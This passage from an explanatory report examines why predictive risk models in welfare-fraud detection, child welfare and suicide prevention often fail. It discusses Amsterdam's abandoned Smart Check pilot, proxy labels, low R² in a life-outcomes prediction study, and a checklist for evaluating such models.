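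The model's label was whether an application had needed further investigation, which Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch investigative newsroom, called "investigation worthy", not whether fraud had been proven. This makes precision hard to interpret. Suppose the model flags 100 applications, and staff agree that 60 deserve investigation and find 15 errors, three of them deliberate. Precision would be 60% for the model's label, 15% for errors and 3% for fraud.

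Staff suspicion also affects which applications have informative labels, and fraud in applications that nobody questioned would count as honest claims.

Fairness tests have the same weakness. Lighthouse Reports' method compares how well the model finds "investigation-worthy" men and women, or Dutch citizens and others. A model could pass such a test even if past staff had been quicker to suspect one group.

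Amsterdam took these risks seriously and revised its model when tests showed biased results. The city then tried the model on live applications. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that this pilot showed the system was neither fair nor effective. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account of the investigation, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system.

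The pilot was valuable because it tested the model on new applicants before the city adopted it. The project's failure shows that a model corrected on old records may still be unfair to the next group of people, though one failure does not show that every fraud model must fail.

A city could get better labels by investigating a small random sample of applications, including some that look ordinary. Staff can check an applicant's income or address soon after the application arrives. Random checks would still burden honest applicants, so the city would have to decide how many to make.

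### Whether more data or better models would help

Developers often hope that richer data or a more flexible model will solve these problems. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, 2026) tested how much these help with predicting 484 outcomes for American children and their families, including household income, the child's health and whether a school had ever suspended the child.

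The survey had followed families since their child was born in a large US city between 1998 and 2000. The researchers used more than 15,000 facts recorded by age nine to predict outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model on one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another.

They measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model was no better than the average. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight and whether the child's parents were married to each other.

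A low R² does not always mean that a score is useless for a rare outcome. Suppose a calibrated model gives one level of risk to the people it flags and another to everyone else. Then:

R² = (precision − prevalence)² × share flagged ÷ [(1 − share flagged) × prevalence × (1 − prevalence)]

By this formula, Hello Baby's flag has an R² of only about 0.10, although the removal rate in its top 5% is 11 times the overall rate. For an outcome with a prevalence of 2%, a flag on the top 5% with an R² of 0.03 would have a precision of about 13%, more than six times the prevalence. But many of the 484 outcomes are not rare events, and for an outcome like household income, an R² of 0.03 would mean the model explained almost none of the variation.

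The study's comparison with simpler models is more useful to an agency. Cantrell and colleagues also predicted each outcome from the single most informative fact about the family. The best complex model improved R² over this simple model by a median of only 0.01. Among the tenth of outcomes easiest to predict, the median gain was 0.06.

More complex models have not predicted suicide much better than simpler ones either. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found the same median AUC, 0.82, for models with more candidate predictors than recorded cases and for models with fewer.

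There are good reasons not to apply the life-outcomes results directly to child welfare:

- The researchers trained their models on part of a sample of only 2,121 families. Government databases cover many more people, which can improve accuracy, although the gains shrink as the data grow.
- The models predicted six years ahead, and many agencies predict over much shorter periods.
- Developers working on one outcome can tailor a model to it more closely.
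- Newer methods, such as models already trained on many other tables of data, might do better. Cantrell and colleagues did not test them.

Other differences probably made the researchers' task easier. Their survey asked about parenting, health and family relationships, which agency records cover poorly. They also trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same period, but an agency has to make predictions about families who arrive later, when laws or services may have changed.

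Collecting more relevant information may improve predictions more than adding records. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study by Sivak and others in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a national population register did, largely because the survey asked people whether they planned to have children.

Better prediction would not correct a bad label. A more accurate model of health spending would have reproduced the unequal spending more closely. Better prediction also would not raise the maximum precision possible for the veterans' suicide model.

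### A checklist for reading a risk model

1. How common is the outcome among the people the agency will score, over the period that matters for the decision? For recently discharged patients, the estimated number of false alarms per correct suicide warning rises from 77 over a year to at least 4,600 over a day.
2. Did researchers choose the study's cases by their outcomes? The Turkish study of suicide attempts had a precision of 83.5%, but the same flag would have a precision of about 9% in the general population.
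3. Who had to act before a label could exist? Smart Check learned from applications that staff had thought worth investigating, so fraud that nobody suspected looked like honesty.
4. Do people with the same score also have similar results on a second measure of what the agency cares about? Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs but different numbers of illnesses.
5. Has anyone tested the model on new people and checked its probabilities? Of 38 studies of violence prediction, three tested a model on outside data and eight reported calibration.
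6. How much better is the model than a simple rule or the staff's present method? For the typical life outcome, thousands of complex models improved R² by only 0.01 over a single fact.
7. What happens to the people it flags, and to those it does not? A follow-up call may be worthwhile even if most suicide warnings are false, but more than half of suicides occur among people whom the models class as low-risk.
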